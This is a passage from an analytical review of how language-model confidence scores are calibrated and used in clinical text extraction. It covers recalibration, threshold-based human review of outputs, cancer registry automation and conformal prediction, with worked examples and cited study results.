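Here $\mathrm{credit}_m$ is the average credit in group $m$, and the other symbols mean the same as in ECE.

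Suppose a text mentions "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" and a model extracts only "pulmonary disease". A word-level F1 score is one simple way to give partial credit. Precision is 1 because both extracted words are correct, and recall is 0.5 because the model found two of the four words, so F1 is 0.67. Suppose also that this is one of five outputs, each with a confidence of 0.80, and that three of the others are exactly right and one is entirely wrong. Strict accuracy is 3/5, or 0.60, which gives an ECE of 0.20. Average credit is 3.67/5, or 0.73, which gives a Flex-ECE of 0.07.

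Partial credit is fairer than exact matching to a model that finds the right disease but drops an adjective. But if the text mentions "type 1 diabetes" and the model extracts "type 2 diabetes", it still gets 0.67 because two of the three words match, even though it has named a different disease. Partial credit also makes scores ambiguous. A calibrated 0.67 could mean that two in three outputs are entirely right or that every output is two-thirds right, and a reviewer would want to treat these cases differently.

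### Results on BLURB

Before recalibration, the models were poorly calibrated. Average Flex-ECE ranged from 23.9% for extracting the elements of clinical trials (population, intervention, comparison and outcome) to 46.6% for relation extraction. At 46.6%, a model might report 90% confidence and receive less than half the available credit. Medicine-Llama3-8B, a small model adapted to medicine, had the lowest overall average, 29.8%. Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model from 2022, ranked first on five of the 13 datasets.

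On these tasks, sampling agreement had an average error of 27.3%, compared with 42.0% for verbalized confidence and 44.2% for a hybrid of the two. De Oliveira and colleagues describe a hybrid that starts with the verbalized score and raises or lowers it according to the agreement among samples.

That ordering doesn't hold everywhere, so a hospital can't pick a scoring method from the BLURB averages alone. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* tested newer models and found that a hybrid score was best calibrated for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude, the hybrid had an ECE of 0.192, compared with 0.304 for the share of runs that gave the majority answer, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

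IQVIA's earlier test of GPT-3.5 and MedLLaMA 13B, an open medical model, includes figures for finding entity names, the task that covers disease mentions:

| | GPT-3.5 | MedLLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition: task performance | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Calibration error, verbalized confidence | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Calibration error, sampling agreement | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Calibration error, hybrid | 0.34 | 0.56 |
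| Relation extraction: task performance | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, sampling agreement | 0.44 | 0.13 |

de Oliveira and colleagues conclude that MedLLaMA was more reliable than GPT-3.5 when the scores came from sampling. In relation extraction, though, MedLLaMA's performance was only 0.14. Its scores must mostly have been low as well, so they would have warned users not to rely on it. That is useful, but no hospital would choose this model to extract relations. Calibration can show how far to trust a model without making the model worth using.

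Recalibration with isotonic regression and histogram binning reduced the study's best average errors to between 0.1% and 4.1%. These results aren't typical, but other tests have found similar improvements. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) recalibrated verbalized confidence from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about medical images. On open-ended questions, isotonic regression cut the average ECE from 0.419 to 0.035, while changing the prompt cut it only to 0.356. Adaptive calibration error, which puts equal numbers of outputs in each group, fell less, from 0.418 to 0.096, so part of the apparent improvement depended on how the evaluators grouped the outputs.

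Newer models sometimes need little recalibration. In *Unknown is not normal* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted whether clinical findings were present or absent, and its verbalized confidence had an ECE of only 0.014, which isotonic regression lowered to 0.002. The BLURB study's finding that uncorrected calibration is "very poor" should therefore be limited to the models and tasks it tested.

Even excellent calibration on extracted findings doesn't make a clinical conclusion safe. On 125 real case reports, the findings that Haiku extracted were enough to determine the HEART score, a risk score for patients with chest pain, in only 12.8% of cases. Treating every missing finding as normal put 22% of patients in the right risk category.

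### A model that improved while its calibration worsened

In *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, Manal Abumelha and colleagues trained Mistral Nemo, an open model, on notes that medical students had written for a US licensing exam. Each case had a set list of details, such as symptoms and past illnesses, for the model to find in the notes. After ordinary training on examples, the researchers added a second phase that penalized wrong extractions more heavily when the model's confidence was high.

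With 100 training notes, the F1 score rose from 0.819 to 0.986 over the five rounds of the second phase, and the Brier score improved from 0.087 to 0.036. But ECE rose from 0.060 to 0.147, because average confidence stayed near 0.84. The final F1 score was about 0.146 higher than average confidence, so nearly all the calibration error was underconfidence. This is probably because training penalized confident mistakes without rewarding confidence in correct answers. Anyone choosing among the five versions by ECE alone would have kept the first, which performed worst.

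Abumelha and colleagues reasonably argue that underconfidence is preferable to overconfidence when errors have serious consequences, but underconfidence also leads to unnecessary review. In the final version, outputs scored between 0.8 and 0.9 had an average F1 of at least 0.93, so sending everything below 0.9 to a person would waste most of that person's time. They also point out that their ECE falls within the range of 0.12 to 0.44 that they take from the BLURB study, but that study judged its models' calibration to be very poor, so the comparison does little to show that their own calibration is good.

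A supporter of calibration would say that this is the easiest kind of error to fix, because adding about 0.15 to most scores would remove nearly all of it. Abumelha and colleagues did not recalibrate because doing so would have used up some of their scarce labelled notes. A single adjustment would also treat an extracted word such as "fever" the same way in every exam case, although it can be right for one case and wrong for another.

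### What recalibration leaves out

The "fever" problem is general. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, express it by splitting the expected Brier score of a recalibrated score into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-\tau(P))^2]=N+I+\mathbb{E}[(\tau(P)-q(P))^2]$$

$P$ is the original score, $\tau(P)$ is the recalibrated score, and $Y$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. $q(P)$ is the true share of outputs with original score $P$ that are correct, so the last term is the miscalibration, the only part that recalibration can reduce. $N$ is the uncertainty that would remain even if the score used all the available information about each case. $I$ measures how much the chance of being correct varies among outputs with the same score.

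Suppose a model extracts one disease from each of 1,000 notes and scores every output 0.97. It is right on 96% of the 900 notes about adults but only 36% of the 100 notes about newborns, so 90% of the outputs are right overall. $N$ is 0.0576, $I$ is 0.0324 and the miscalibration is 0.0049. Recalibration changes every score to 0.90 and removes the miscalibration, so ECE falls to zero, as it did for the constant score in the earlier example. Each output about a newborn now has a score of 0.90 but only a 36% chance of being right.

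Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, call this hidden variation "grouping loss" and found it in modern image and language classifiers. Grouping loss is the most serious objection to treating calibration as a measure of trustworthiness, because clinicians decide about one patient at a time.

Recalibration also can't add information that would help sort outputs. In *Beyond Agreement*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, extract diseases, chemicals, genes and other entities from biomedical text. They scored each candidate entity by how many models agreed on it, and aimed for 95% precision. The raw count and its isotonic recalibration selected the same 293 candidates, 14 of them wrong. A scorer trained on further information, including the form of each name, selected 1,340 candidates at 93.9% precision.

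Extra information about the candidates still didn't help with entities that none of the eight models had found, which were about 12% of the annotated mentions. In the exam-note study, the best model invented 311 features on the larger test set but missed 708.

A low error after recalibration also depends on the labels. Cao and colleagues note that "correct" in their datasets means that an output follows the annotation rules, not that it has been independently verified as biomedical truth. Annotators of the exam notes agreed 97% of the time on whether a feature was present, but they agreed on its exact text with an F1 of only 84%. Because the experts who wrote the labels disagreed by far more than 0.1%, a calibration error of 0.1% can't mean that a score matches the truth to within 0.1%.

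The labels also have to come from cases like those the hospital will see. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme example with conventional kidney-disease classifiers. Their ECE after recalibration rose from at most 0.022 to at least 0.68 on a second dataset with fewer sick patients and seven filled-in variables.

### How supporters can reply

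Supporters can accept most of this and still defend calibration as necessary. If nobody has checked how often outputs scored 0.90 are correct, a clinician has even less reason to rely on that score for one patient. Boie and colleagues ask for calibration alongside accuracy. A hospital already needs labelled local cases to measure a model's accuracy, so measuring calibration on the same cases adds little work.

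For hidden groups, *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) proposes recalibrating each group separately. In the invented example, adult notes would get a score of 0.96 and newborn notes 0.36. This works well when the hospital knows which groups matter and has enough labels for each. If 16 of 20 labelled outputs for a rare disease are right, the true share of right outputs could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. A patient also belongs to many groups at once, by age, disease, language and ward, so the number of labels needed grows quickly.

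Dey and colleagues partly address the shortage of labels by training a separate predictor of correctness on labelled cases. They apply it to unlabelled cases from the new setting and use its predictions to adjust the scores. The predictor can be wrong about individual outputs as long as its errors average out among outputs with the same score. Someone still has to label a sample from the new setting to check whether the adjustment helped, and Dey and colleagues recommend keeping the original scores unless it did. Supporters of calibration also have reason for caution, because in the experiments a lower prediction error did not always lead to better decisions about which answers to review.

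## The case for letting scores decide which outputs people review

Supporters of selective review want staff to accept outputs with high confidence scores and send the rest to reviewers, who can then spend their time where errors are most common. The scores do not have to be calibrated for this to work. They can all be too high, provided that wrong outputs tend to score lower than right ones. If reviewers have time for 3,000 reports a month, staff can send them the 3,000 with the lowest scores.

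### Errors at different acceptance rates

Suppose staff accept every output with a score of at least $\tau$ (selective prediction) and hand the others to a person (deferral). The acceptance rate $A$ and the error rate $R$ among accepted outputs are

$$A(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau],\qquad R(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]\,(1-y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[s_i\ge\tau]}$$

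where $s_i$ is the score of output $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Plotting $R$ against $A$ for every threshold gives a risk curve. At an acceptance rate of 100%, $R$ is the model's overall error rate. If the scores rank outputs well, $R$ falls as the threshold rises and fewer outputs pass.

In *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?*, Mallick and Roy (2026) measured three points on such a curve. They used 1,113 reports on mouth cancer from one hospital in India and asked 25 questions about each, such as whether the cancer had invaded a nerve. Their fastest model, Tev1, has 4 billion parameters. Like OmniMed-Jev, it chooses from a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each.

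| Lowest score accepted | Acceptance rate | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 8.3% |
| 0.90 | 69.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.95 | 60.0% | 1.1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 sends another 9.7% of the answers to review, and about one in ten of those is wrong. The error rate for all answers scored 0.90 or higher is only 2.3%, so answers just above 0.90 are wrong much more often than that average.

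### When a review is worth its cost

In 1970 C. K. Chow showed that a pattern-recognition system should reject a case instead of classifying it whenever the chance of error exceeds a limit set by how undesirable errors and rejections are. The same reasoning applies to review, but it must also account for the errors reviewers miss.

Let $p$ be the chance that an output is right, $L$ the cost of an error, $c$ the cost of a review and $r$ the chance that a reviewer catches an error. Accepting the output has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$. Reviewing it costs $c$ plus the errors that the reviewer misses, $(1-p)(1-r)L$. Review is cheaper when

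$$(1-p)\,r\,L>c,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad p<1-\frac{c}{rL}$$

The earlier example, with a two-minute check and a 40-minute error, assumed that reviewers catch every error, which gave a threshold of 0.95. If they catch 85% of errors, the threshold falls to 0.94, and if they catch half, it falls to 0.90. Less effective reviewers should therefore review fewer outputs, because each review prevents less harm. Reviewers can also change right answers to wrong ones. If they do this to 1% of right answers and catch 85% of errors, the threshold falls to 0.93.

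Unlike picking a fixed number of low-scoring reports, applying this rule requires calibrated scores.

### A worked example

Suppose a model processes 10,000 reports and makes 800 errors. Staff accept the 7,000 highest-scoring reports without review, and 1.5% of these, or 105, are wrong. Reviewers check the other 3,000, which contain the remaining 695 errors. They catch 85% of those and miss about 104, so about 209 of the 800 errors remain. Reviewing all 10,000 reports at the same catch rate would leave 120.

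| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Errors left: 3,000 lowest-scored reviewed | Errors left: 3,000 random reports reviewed | Errors left: all 10,000 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 105 | 560 | 0 |
| 85% | 209 | 596 | 120 |
| 60% | 383 | 656 | 320 |
| 40% | 522 | 704 | 480 |

At a catch rate of 85%, reviewers find an error in about one in five reports they read from the low-scoring group. Reading the other 7,000 reports would uncover only 89 more errors, or one in 78 reports. At two minutes a report, that is more than two and a half hours of reading for each error found.

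The comparison also assumes that reviewers stay equally alert however much they read. If reading all 10,000 reports lowered their catch rate below about 74%, full review would leave more errors than selective review at 85%. This possibility is the best argument for selective review, but it depends on how reviewers perform under each workload. Under selective review, even perfect reviewers would leave the 105 errors in the unread reports. Reducing that number would require a higher threshold or a score that ranks outputs better.

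Published simulations often assume perfect reviewers. Mallick and Roy made this assumption when they estimated that human review of the 40% of Tev1 answers scored below 0.95 would raise accuracy from 91.7% to 99.3%. If reviewers caught only 85% of the errors in those answers, accuracy would be about 98.2%. GLM-5.3-flash, a stronger model that they ran through a cloud service, reached 98.6% without review. A hospital that can use a better model may gain more from doing so than from reviewing a weaker model's output, although using a cloud service means sending reports outside the hospital.

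### Three systems tested on past records

Many deferral systems give the reviewer only the case. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, also gave the reviewer the model's main reasons for and against a finding, a conclusion and a probability. They used 100 MRI reports on the lower spine and asked about three kinds of narrowing at each of six levels, which gave 1,800 yes-or-no labels, about 95% of them "absent". The models were derived from Llama 2, so the results are dated.

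The system defers the cases whose probability of narrowing is closest to 0.5. After training, a 13-billion-parameter model used the probability it wrote in its answer to decide which cases to defer. Its accuracy on the cases it kept averaged 98.7% across all possible deferral rates. A small classifier that read the model's internal activity averaged 99.7%. Both figures look less impressive given that always answering "absent" would be 95% accurate.

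The same imbalance distorts ECE. Most probabilities are near zero, so the group of easy "absent" cases has most of the weight, and large errors among the few higher probabilities hardly count. Strong and colleagues propose an imbalanced version that gives every group some extra weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\mathrm{Imb}}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[(1-\gamma)\frac{n_m}{N}+\frac{\gamma}{M}\right]\left|\bar{y}_m-\bar{h}_m\right|$$

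In group $m$, $\bar{h}_m$ is the average predicted probability of narrowing and $\bar{y}_m$ is the share of cases that have it. They set $\gamma$ to 0.3. Suppose one group has 950 cases and a gap of 0.01, and another has 50 cases and a gap of 0.40. The ordinary ECE would be 0.03 and the imbalanced ECE would be 0.08. In their test, the classifier's ECE was 0.01 and its imbalanced ECE was 0.08.

The new measure exposes a problem, but it also gives more weight to groups with very little data. Only about 27 of the 540 labels in the test set would have been positive, so a few cases could change the result noticeably. The choice of $\gamma$ is also a matter of judgment.

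In a pilot study, 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them spine specialists, judged the 30 most uncertain cases. When participants disagreed with the model, they saw its guidance and could change their answer. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better than the model alone. Participants who agreed with the model moved straight on, so the procedure couldn't correct shared errors. It also didn't separate the effect of the guidance from the effect of learning that the model disagreed.

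*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories of bone, joint and related complaints. Its model is an encoder, a smaller kind of language model that classifies text without generating any. The system accepts a category only if the model's confidence is above a threshold, the symptoms in the note support the category, and a language check finds no problem.

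On 5,000 notes, the system accepted 72.3% without review. Accuracy was 71.5% across all notes and 84.4% among the accepted ones. About 861 of the 1,425 errors went to review, and the other 564 were in accepted notes. If reviewers caught 70% of the errors sent to them, a rate Ali and colleagues assume only for illustration, about 822 notes, or 16% of the total, would still be wrong. Selective review therefore can't make up for a model this inaccurate unless the threshold for accepting notes is much stricter.

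The starting accuracy is also 16 points lower than the 87.9% the same model scored on the full test set. Random sampling can't plausibly explain a gap that large on 5,000 notes. The result is weak evidence for how the system would perform elsewhere.

The right answer is harder to define for treatment decisions. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to predict which drugs doctors in Uganda had prescribed to children with epilepsy. Their software refined the model's prompt using local records and kept several versions of it. The confidence score for a combination of drugs was its weighted support across those versions.

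| Cases accepted | Agreement with prescriber, first group of patients | Agreement with prescriber, second group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 75% |
| Most confident half | 90% | 95% |
| Most confident quarter | 96% | 99% |

The score separated the cases well, since agreement in the less confident half must have been only about 50% and 55%. But agreement with the prescriber doesn't prove that a treatment was the best one. Rajesh and colleagues point out that local prescriptions also reflect which drugs are available and affordable, so a confident match may only mean that the model has learned which drugs are in short supply. They also require a clinician to oversee every recommendation in any future use, so the system would save specialists' time but still need a clinician.

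### Cancer registries that accept codes automatically

Cancer registries in the United States already use score thresholds in routine work to decide which outputs of an automatic system to accept and which to leave to a person. The system takes pathology reports and records each tumour's site, more exact location, cell type, side of the body and behaviour, such as whether it is invasive. Registry staff have traditionally done this by hand. The system is a purpose-built neural network, not a large language model, but the choice between accepting an output and leaving it to a person is the same for both.

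*Using ensembles and distillation to optimize the deployment of deep learning models* describes one way to set the threshold. State registries agreed on an error rate below 3%. Researchers then tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and chose the lowest that gave at least 97% accuracy on labelled validation reports. This lets the people who use the data decide how much error is acceptable, although reaching the target on past reports doesn't guarantee reaching it on new ones.

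In early 2024 the US National Cancer Institute reported that 19 registries automatically coded 23% to 27% of pathology reports with more than 98% accuracy. It estimated the saving at about 14,000 hours of work a year. In September 2024, Hanson (2024), in *AI in Medicine*, reported 22 registries. One of her slides gives a coding rate of about 32% (270,000 reports), and another repeats the range of 23% to 27% (about 230,000). For reports below the confidence threshold, staff see the system's predictions as suggestions.

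These figures support selective review, but the acceptance rate is modest. At least two-thirds of the reports still needed a person, and NCI aimed for a 50% acceptance rate by the end of 2024. If the saving of 14,000 hours refers to about 230,000 reports, it is less than four minutes per report.

The system may also have made registry data available sooner. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which developed the software, the delay between a cancer diagnosis and the processing of the pathology report fell from 22 months to 14. Hanson, who leads a research group there, says the software played a critical role. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from automatic coding.

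If 98% accuracy means that 2% of reports contain an error, 5,400 of the 270,000 reports would contain one. If the 98% applies to each of the five items separately, up to 10% of the reports could contain at least one wrong code. *CRISS* (2026), which describes a chatbot for registry staff, warns that even small error rates can have significant consequences in large datasets. Human coders make mistakes too, and *CAT*, an earlier study of rules for refusing to classify registry reports, sets the error rate of human experts as the limit for automatic coding. That is a fairer standard than perfection, but registries have to measure human and automatic error rates on the same kind of report, because the reports that pass a threshold are probably easier than average.

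### The chance of an error and the harm it does

A confidence score doesn't measure the harm an error would cause. The threshold rule accounts for that harm through $L$, which varies enormously between findings. Suppose a review takes two minutes and catches 85% of errors, and we express the harm of each error as an equivalent amount of staff time. The harm values below are invented.

| Finding | Cost of an error | Review when the score is below |
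|---|---|---|
| Healed rib fracture | 10 minutes | 0.76 |
| Gallstones | 40 minutes | 0.94 |
| Cancer at the edge of the removed tissue | 2,000 minutes | 0.999 |

A hospital that used a threshold of 0.94 for all three would review many rib fracture findings for little benefit and accept cancer findings that it should check. The right threshold can also depend on which answer the model gives. A wrong "no cancer at the edge" may leave a patient without further treatment, while a surgeon is likely to look again at a wrong "cancer at the edge".

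Mallick and Roy report how well Tev1 detected cancer at the edge, or margin, of removed tissue. Surgeons look for this because it suggests that some of the tumour may still be in the patient. Tev1 detected only 16 of 33 such cases. Its ECE over all fields was still low, at 0.026, partly because the 17 missed cases were a tiny fraction of the 27,825 answers. A pooled error rate would hardly change if the model had missed all 33.

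Some errors also came with high scores. In 532 reports, the surgeon had removed no bone, but Tev1 never chose "bone not resected" and labelled these reports "not involved". Only 50% of its answers about bone were right, although their average probability was 0.845. Mallick and Roy conclude that a threshold can't catch such consistent errors. They recommend testing each field separately, using the model only for fields where it does well, and having a person review reports with contradictory answers.

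Supporters of selective review can adopt all of this and set a threshold for each finding. For serious findings, though, the threshold may be too high to test. A hospital would need about 2,500 labelled outputs scored above 0.999, with no errors among them, to be reasonably sure that such outputs are wrong no more often than the rule allows. Reviewing every output about that finding would often be simpler. At two minutes each, checking all 1,113 margin answers would take about 37 hours.

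A single threshold can also distort the accepted data. Hanson reports on a similar registry model, then still in testing, that detects metastasis (the spread of cancer to other parts of the body). A threshold of 0.955 withheld 48% of the reports with metastasis but only 18% of those without it. Metastasis was present in 25% of all the reports but would be present in only about 18% of the accepted ones, so anyone who analyzed the accepted reports before people had finished reviewing the rest would underestimate how common it is. Sending more of the serious cases to people may still be desirable.

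### How selective review changes the work

The acceptance rate overstates the time saved if the accepted outputs are quicker to check than the rest. If, in the example of 10,000 reports, each of the 7,000 high-scoring reports took one minute to check and each of the others took four, full review would take 19,000 minutes and selective review 12,000. Accepting 70% of the reports would then save only 37% of the time.

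Savings also depend on whether reviewers are sent whole reports or individual answers. Only 40% of Tev1's answers scored below 0.95, but at every threshold from 0.8 upward, at least 89% of reports contained at least one answer below the threshold. Sending whole reports to review would therefore save almost nothing. Mallick and Roy recommend sending individual answers, which helps if the reviewer can find the relevant sentence quickly. If the reviewer has to read the whole report to check one answer, much of the saving disappears.

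The cases in the review queue are also harder. In the invented example, the error rate is 8% over all reports and 23% in the queue. In Ali and colleagues' test, 62% of the deferred notes had a wrong category. Some of these notes probably lacked the information needed to choose a category, so people would find them difficult too. A catch rate measured on ordinary reports may therefore be higher than the rate in the queue. Reviewers who see only difficult cases may also work differently from those who see a mixture.

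Reviewers also stop seeing the accepted outputs. If the model starts making high-confidence mistakes on a new form of report, the review queue can look normal. Random audits of accepted outputs can reveal these mistakes, but they take some of the time that the threshold saved.

### Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

Evaluators can account for part of the harm by judging scores on the decisions they lead to. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) propose the Behavioral Alignment Score in *BAS*. A right answer earns 1 point, a withheld answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ reflects the user's caution. At $t=0.95$, one error cancels 19 right answers. The best policy is to accept an answer when its chance of being right is at least $t$, which follows the same reasoning as Chow's.

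Since users differ in caution, BAS averages the result over all values of $t$ from 0 to 1. A model with a stated confidence of $s$ has its answer accepted whenever $t\le s$, so a wrong answer contributes

$$\int_0^s -\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=s+\ln(1-s)$$

and a right answer contributes $s$. A right answer at 0.99 therefore earns 0.99, while a wrong one loses 3.62. At a confidence of 0.60, a wrong answer loses only 0.32. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected contribution is $s+(1-p)\ln(1-s)$, which is highest when $s=p$. BAS is therefore a proper scoring rule, and it punishes confident errors very heavily.

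Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, every model had a positive BAS, from 0.39 to 0.76. On short factual questions outside medicine, every model's BAS was negative. Withholding every answer would score 0, so a user who relied on the stated confidence for those questions would, on average, have done better to accept no answers at all.

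BAS also separates models that score nearly the same on other measures. On the factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had ECEs of 0.681 and 0.688, and their risk curves were almost equally good on average. But their BAS values were −2.97 and −1.26, because more of Llama's wrong answers had confidence close to 1. Nobody would review those errors under any practical threshold.

Recalibration raised Llama's BAS to 0.02, barely better than withholding every answer. Asking the model for three candidate answers with probabilities and using the most likely one raised the original score to −0.25 without labelled examples. Neither change gave a user much reason to accept the answers, although both removed most of the harm from false confidence.

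BAS only partly addresses the problem of severity. An evaluator can give more weight to cautious values of $t$, but someone still has to decide how much worse it is to miss a cancer than a healed fracture, and apply that judgment to each finding. BAS also gives every withheld answer the same value. In a hospital, a person has to review each withheld answer, so its value depends on how long the review takes and whether the reviewer finds the error.

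## The case for thresholds with a statistical guarantee

US cancer registries chose their threshold to reach 97% accuracy on past reports, with no guarantee of the same accuracy on new ones. Supporters of statistical guarantees want hospitals to set thresholds by a rule proven to keep the error rate on new cases below a chosen limit, provided the proof's assumptions hold. In their view, a raw confidence score guarantees nothing by itself, but it doesn't need to be calibrated for the rule to work, because the rule uses labelled cases to set the threshold. If a model gives a score of 0.99 to answers that are right only 80% of the time, the rule sets a stricter threshold or accepts no answers.

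A limit such as "at most 5% of accepted diagnoses are wrong" is also something a hospital can write into a contract and test.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that should contain the right one at least $1-\alpha$ of the time, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the user will tolerate. Researchers often set $\alpha$ to 0.10, as in MedAbstain, the benchmark in *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026).

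The usual version, which Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, applies to exam questions, starts with $m$ labelled cases that played no part in training the model. These are the calibration set. For each case, software computes $s_i=1-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so a high value means that the model gave the correct answer little chance. The software then sorts these values and takes the $k$-th smallest as the cut-off $q$:

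$$k=\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. For a new case $x$, the answer set contains every answer $y$ that the model considers likely enough:

$$C(x)=\{y:\ 1-p_y(x)\le q\}$$

Suppose a hospital has nine labelled cases, with values of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.92, and accepts an error rate of 20%. Then $k$ is 8 and $q$ is 0.70, so the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30. The invented patient from earlier had shares of 0.69 for pulmonary embolism, 0.21 for pneumonia and 0.10 for pericarditis, so her set contains only pulmonary embolism. The set for a patient with shares of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 would contain two diagnoses.

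At $\alpha=0.10$, $k$ is 9 and the minimum probability falls to 0.08, so all three diagnoses enter the first patient's set. At $\alpha=0.05$, $k$ is 10, but there are only nine cases, so the hospital would have to include every possible diagnosis.

The proof is short. Suppose the nine labelled cases and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the ten is equally likely. The new case's value then has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 10. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest, and whenever it is, the set contains the right diagnosis. In general,

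$$P(y\in C(x))\ge 1-\alpha$$

This probability is called coverage. The proof holds even if the model is inaccurate or overconfident, but it assumes exchangeability, which fails if the new patients are sicker than the labelled ones or the hospital changes its note template. Coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, so the true coverage with any one set can be lower. With only nine cases, there is about a 7% chance that it is below 60%.

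### Valid sets can be too large to use

Mariya tested two open models with 7 billion parameters on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic medical exam questions. Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. But at a 90% target, Qwen2.5's sets for the English questions contained an average of 2.5 of the four options. A quarter of the sets listed every option, and only 23% narrowed the choice to one. For Jais, a model built for Arabic, 67% of the sets for Arabic questions listed every option, which would not help a reader choose an answer.

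More accurate models give smaller sets. *ICD coding of death certificates with generative language models* trained a small Llama 3.2 model to code the underlying cause of death on Portuguese death certificates. The model chose the right code 80.6% of the time. At $\alpha=0.10$, the large majority of sets contained a single code, which could let human coders concentrate on the remaining certificates.

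The 90% guarantee covers all the sets together, though, so single-code sets may contain the right code less often than that, and larger sets more often. Staff who accept single-code answers without review need a limit on errors among those answers.

### Limiting the share of accepted outputs that are wrong

Statisticians call the expected share of accepted items that are wrong the false discovery rate (FDR). The simplest way to limit it is to choose the lowest threshold at which no more than $\alpha$ of the accepted outputs in the calibration set are wrong. This is slightly too optimistic, because the same labelled outputs determine the threshold and measure the error. A common correction adds one imaginary error. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, writes it as

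$$\frac{1+\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{1+\text{outputs accepted}}\le\alpha$$

If 10 of 100 accepted outputs are wrong, the corrected error rate is 11/101, or 10.9%, so the threshold fails a 10% target. With nine errors, it passes.

No correction can make a poor model cheap to use. If a model's overall error rate $\mu$ is above the target, staff must withhold at least a share

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

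of its outputs, as Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows. The reasoning is that, at best, every withheld output is wrong. A model with 20% errors and a 10% target would have to withhold at least 11% of its outputs even if its scores ranked them perfectly. A hospital can therefore measure the error rate on a labelled sample and find out whether a target is realistic before it tries any of these methods.

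### Drug labels and chest X-ray reports

*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) applied FDR control to two kinds of medical text. GPT-4.1 extracted drugs, conditions, side effects and other entities from 1,000 drug labels published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). GPT-5-mini compared each entity with the label text and graded it from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as correct. This gave 110,664 entities with both a confidence score and a grade. GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Maverick, an open-weight model, also extracted findings and body parts from 100 chest X-ray reports. These entities counted as correct only if they exactly matched a physician's annotation.

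Each entity's confidence score was the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Shrestha and Kim used half the entities to choose the threshold and the other half to test it.

GPT-4.1 was underconfident on most sections of the drug labels, but both models were overconfident on the X-ray reports, with an ECE of 0.147 for GPT-4.1 and 0.085 for Llama. Shrestha and Kim attribute the reversal to the text, since drug labels follow a standard format while radiologists write in shorthand full of hedges. The grading may also have contributed. GPT-5-mini could give full marks to an entity with one extra word on a drug label, but the same entity would count as wrong on an X-ray report. Either way, a correction learned on one kind of document could make the confidence scores worse on the other.

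Only 2.3% of the drug-label entities were wrong, so with a single threshold for all sections, a 5% target allowed staff to accept everything. Setting a threshold for each section gave very different results:

| Section of the drug label | Entities | Share rejected | Share of accepted entities that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse reactions | 63,442 | 0% | 98.7% |
| Indications and usage | 34,895 | 0% | 97.9% |
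| Drug interactions | 7,251 | 59.8% | 94.8% |
| Contraindications | 2,109 | 41.5% | 96.6% |
| Pediatric use | 1,954 | 100% | none accepted |
| Pregnancy | 545 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Geriatric use | 468 | 0% | 100% |

Only 74.3% of the pediatric entities were right. They make up less than 2% of all entities but about a fifth of the errors (about 500 of 2,557). With the single threshold, the guarantee would hold for the drug labels as a whole even though one in four accepted statements about children was wrong. With the separate thresholds, finding this problem would require reviewing only about 6.5% of all entities.

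The X-ray reports were harder. At a 5% target, no threshold worked for either model. At 10%, the results were:

| | GPT-4.1 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Share of extracted entities that were right | 79.8% | 86.5% |
| Lowest possible rejection rate, by Kotte's formula | 11% | 4% |
| Actual rejection rate | 59.3% | 19.6% |
| Share of accepted entities that were right | 87.6% | 87.0% |

Most of the difference in rejection rates comes from how well the scores ranked the entities. Both models had far more entities rejected than a perfect ranking would require. About three in four rejected entities were correct and did not need review.

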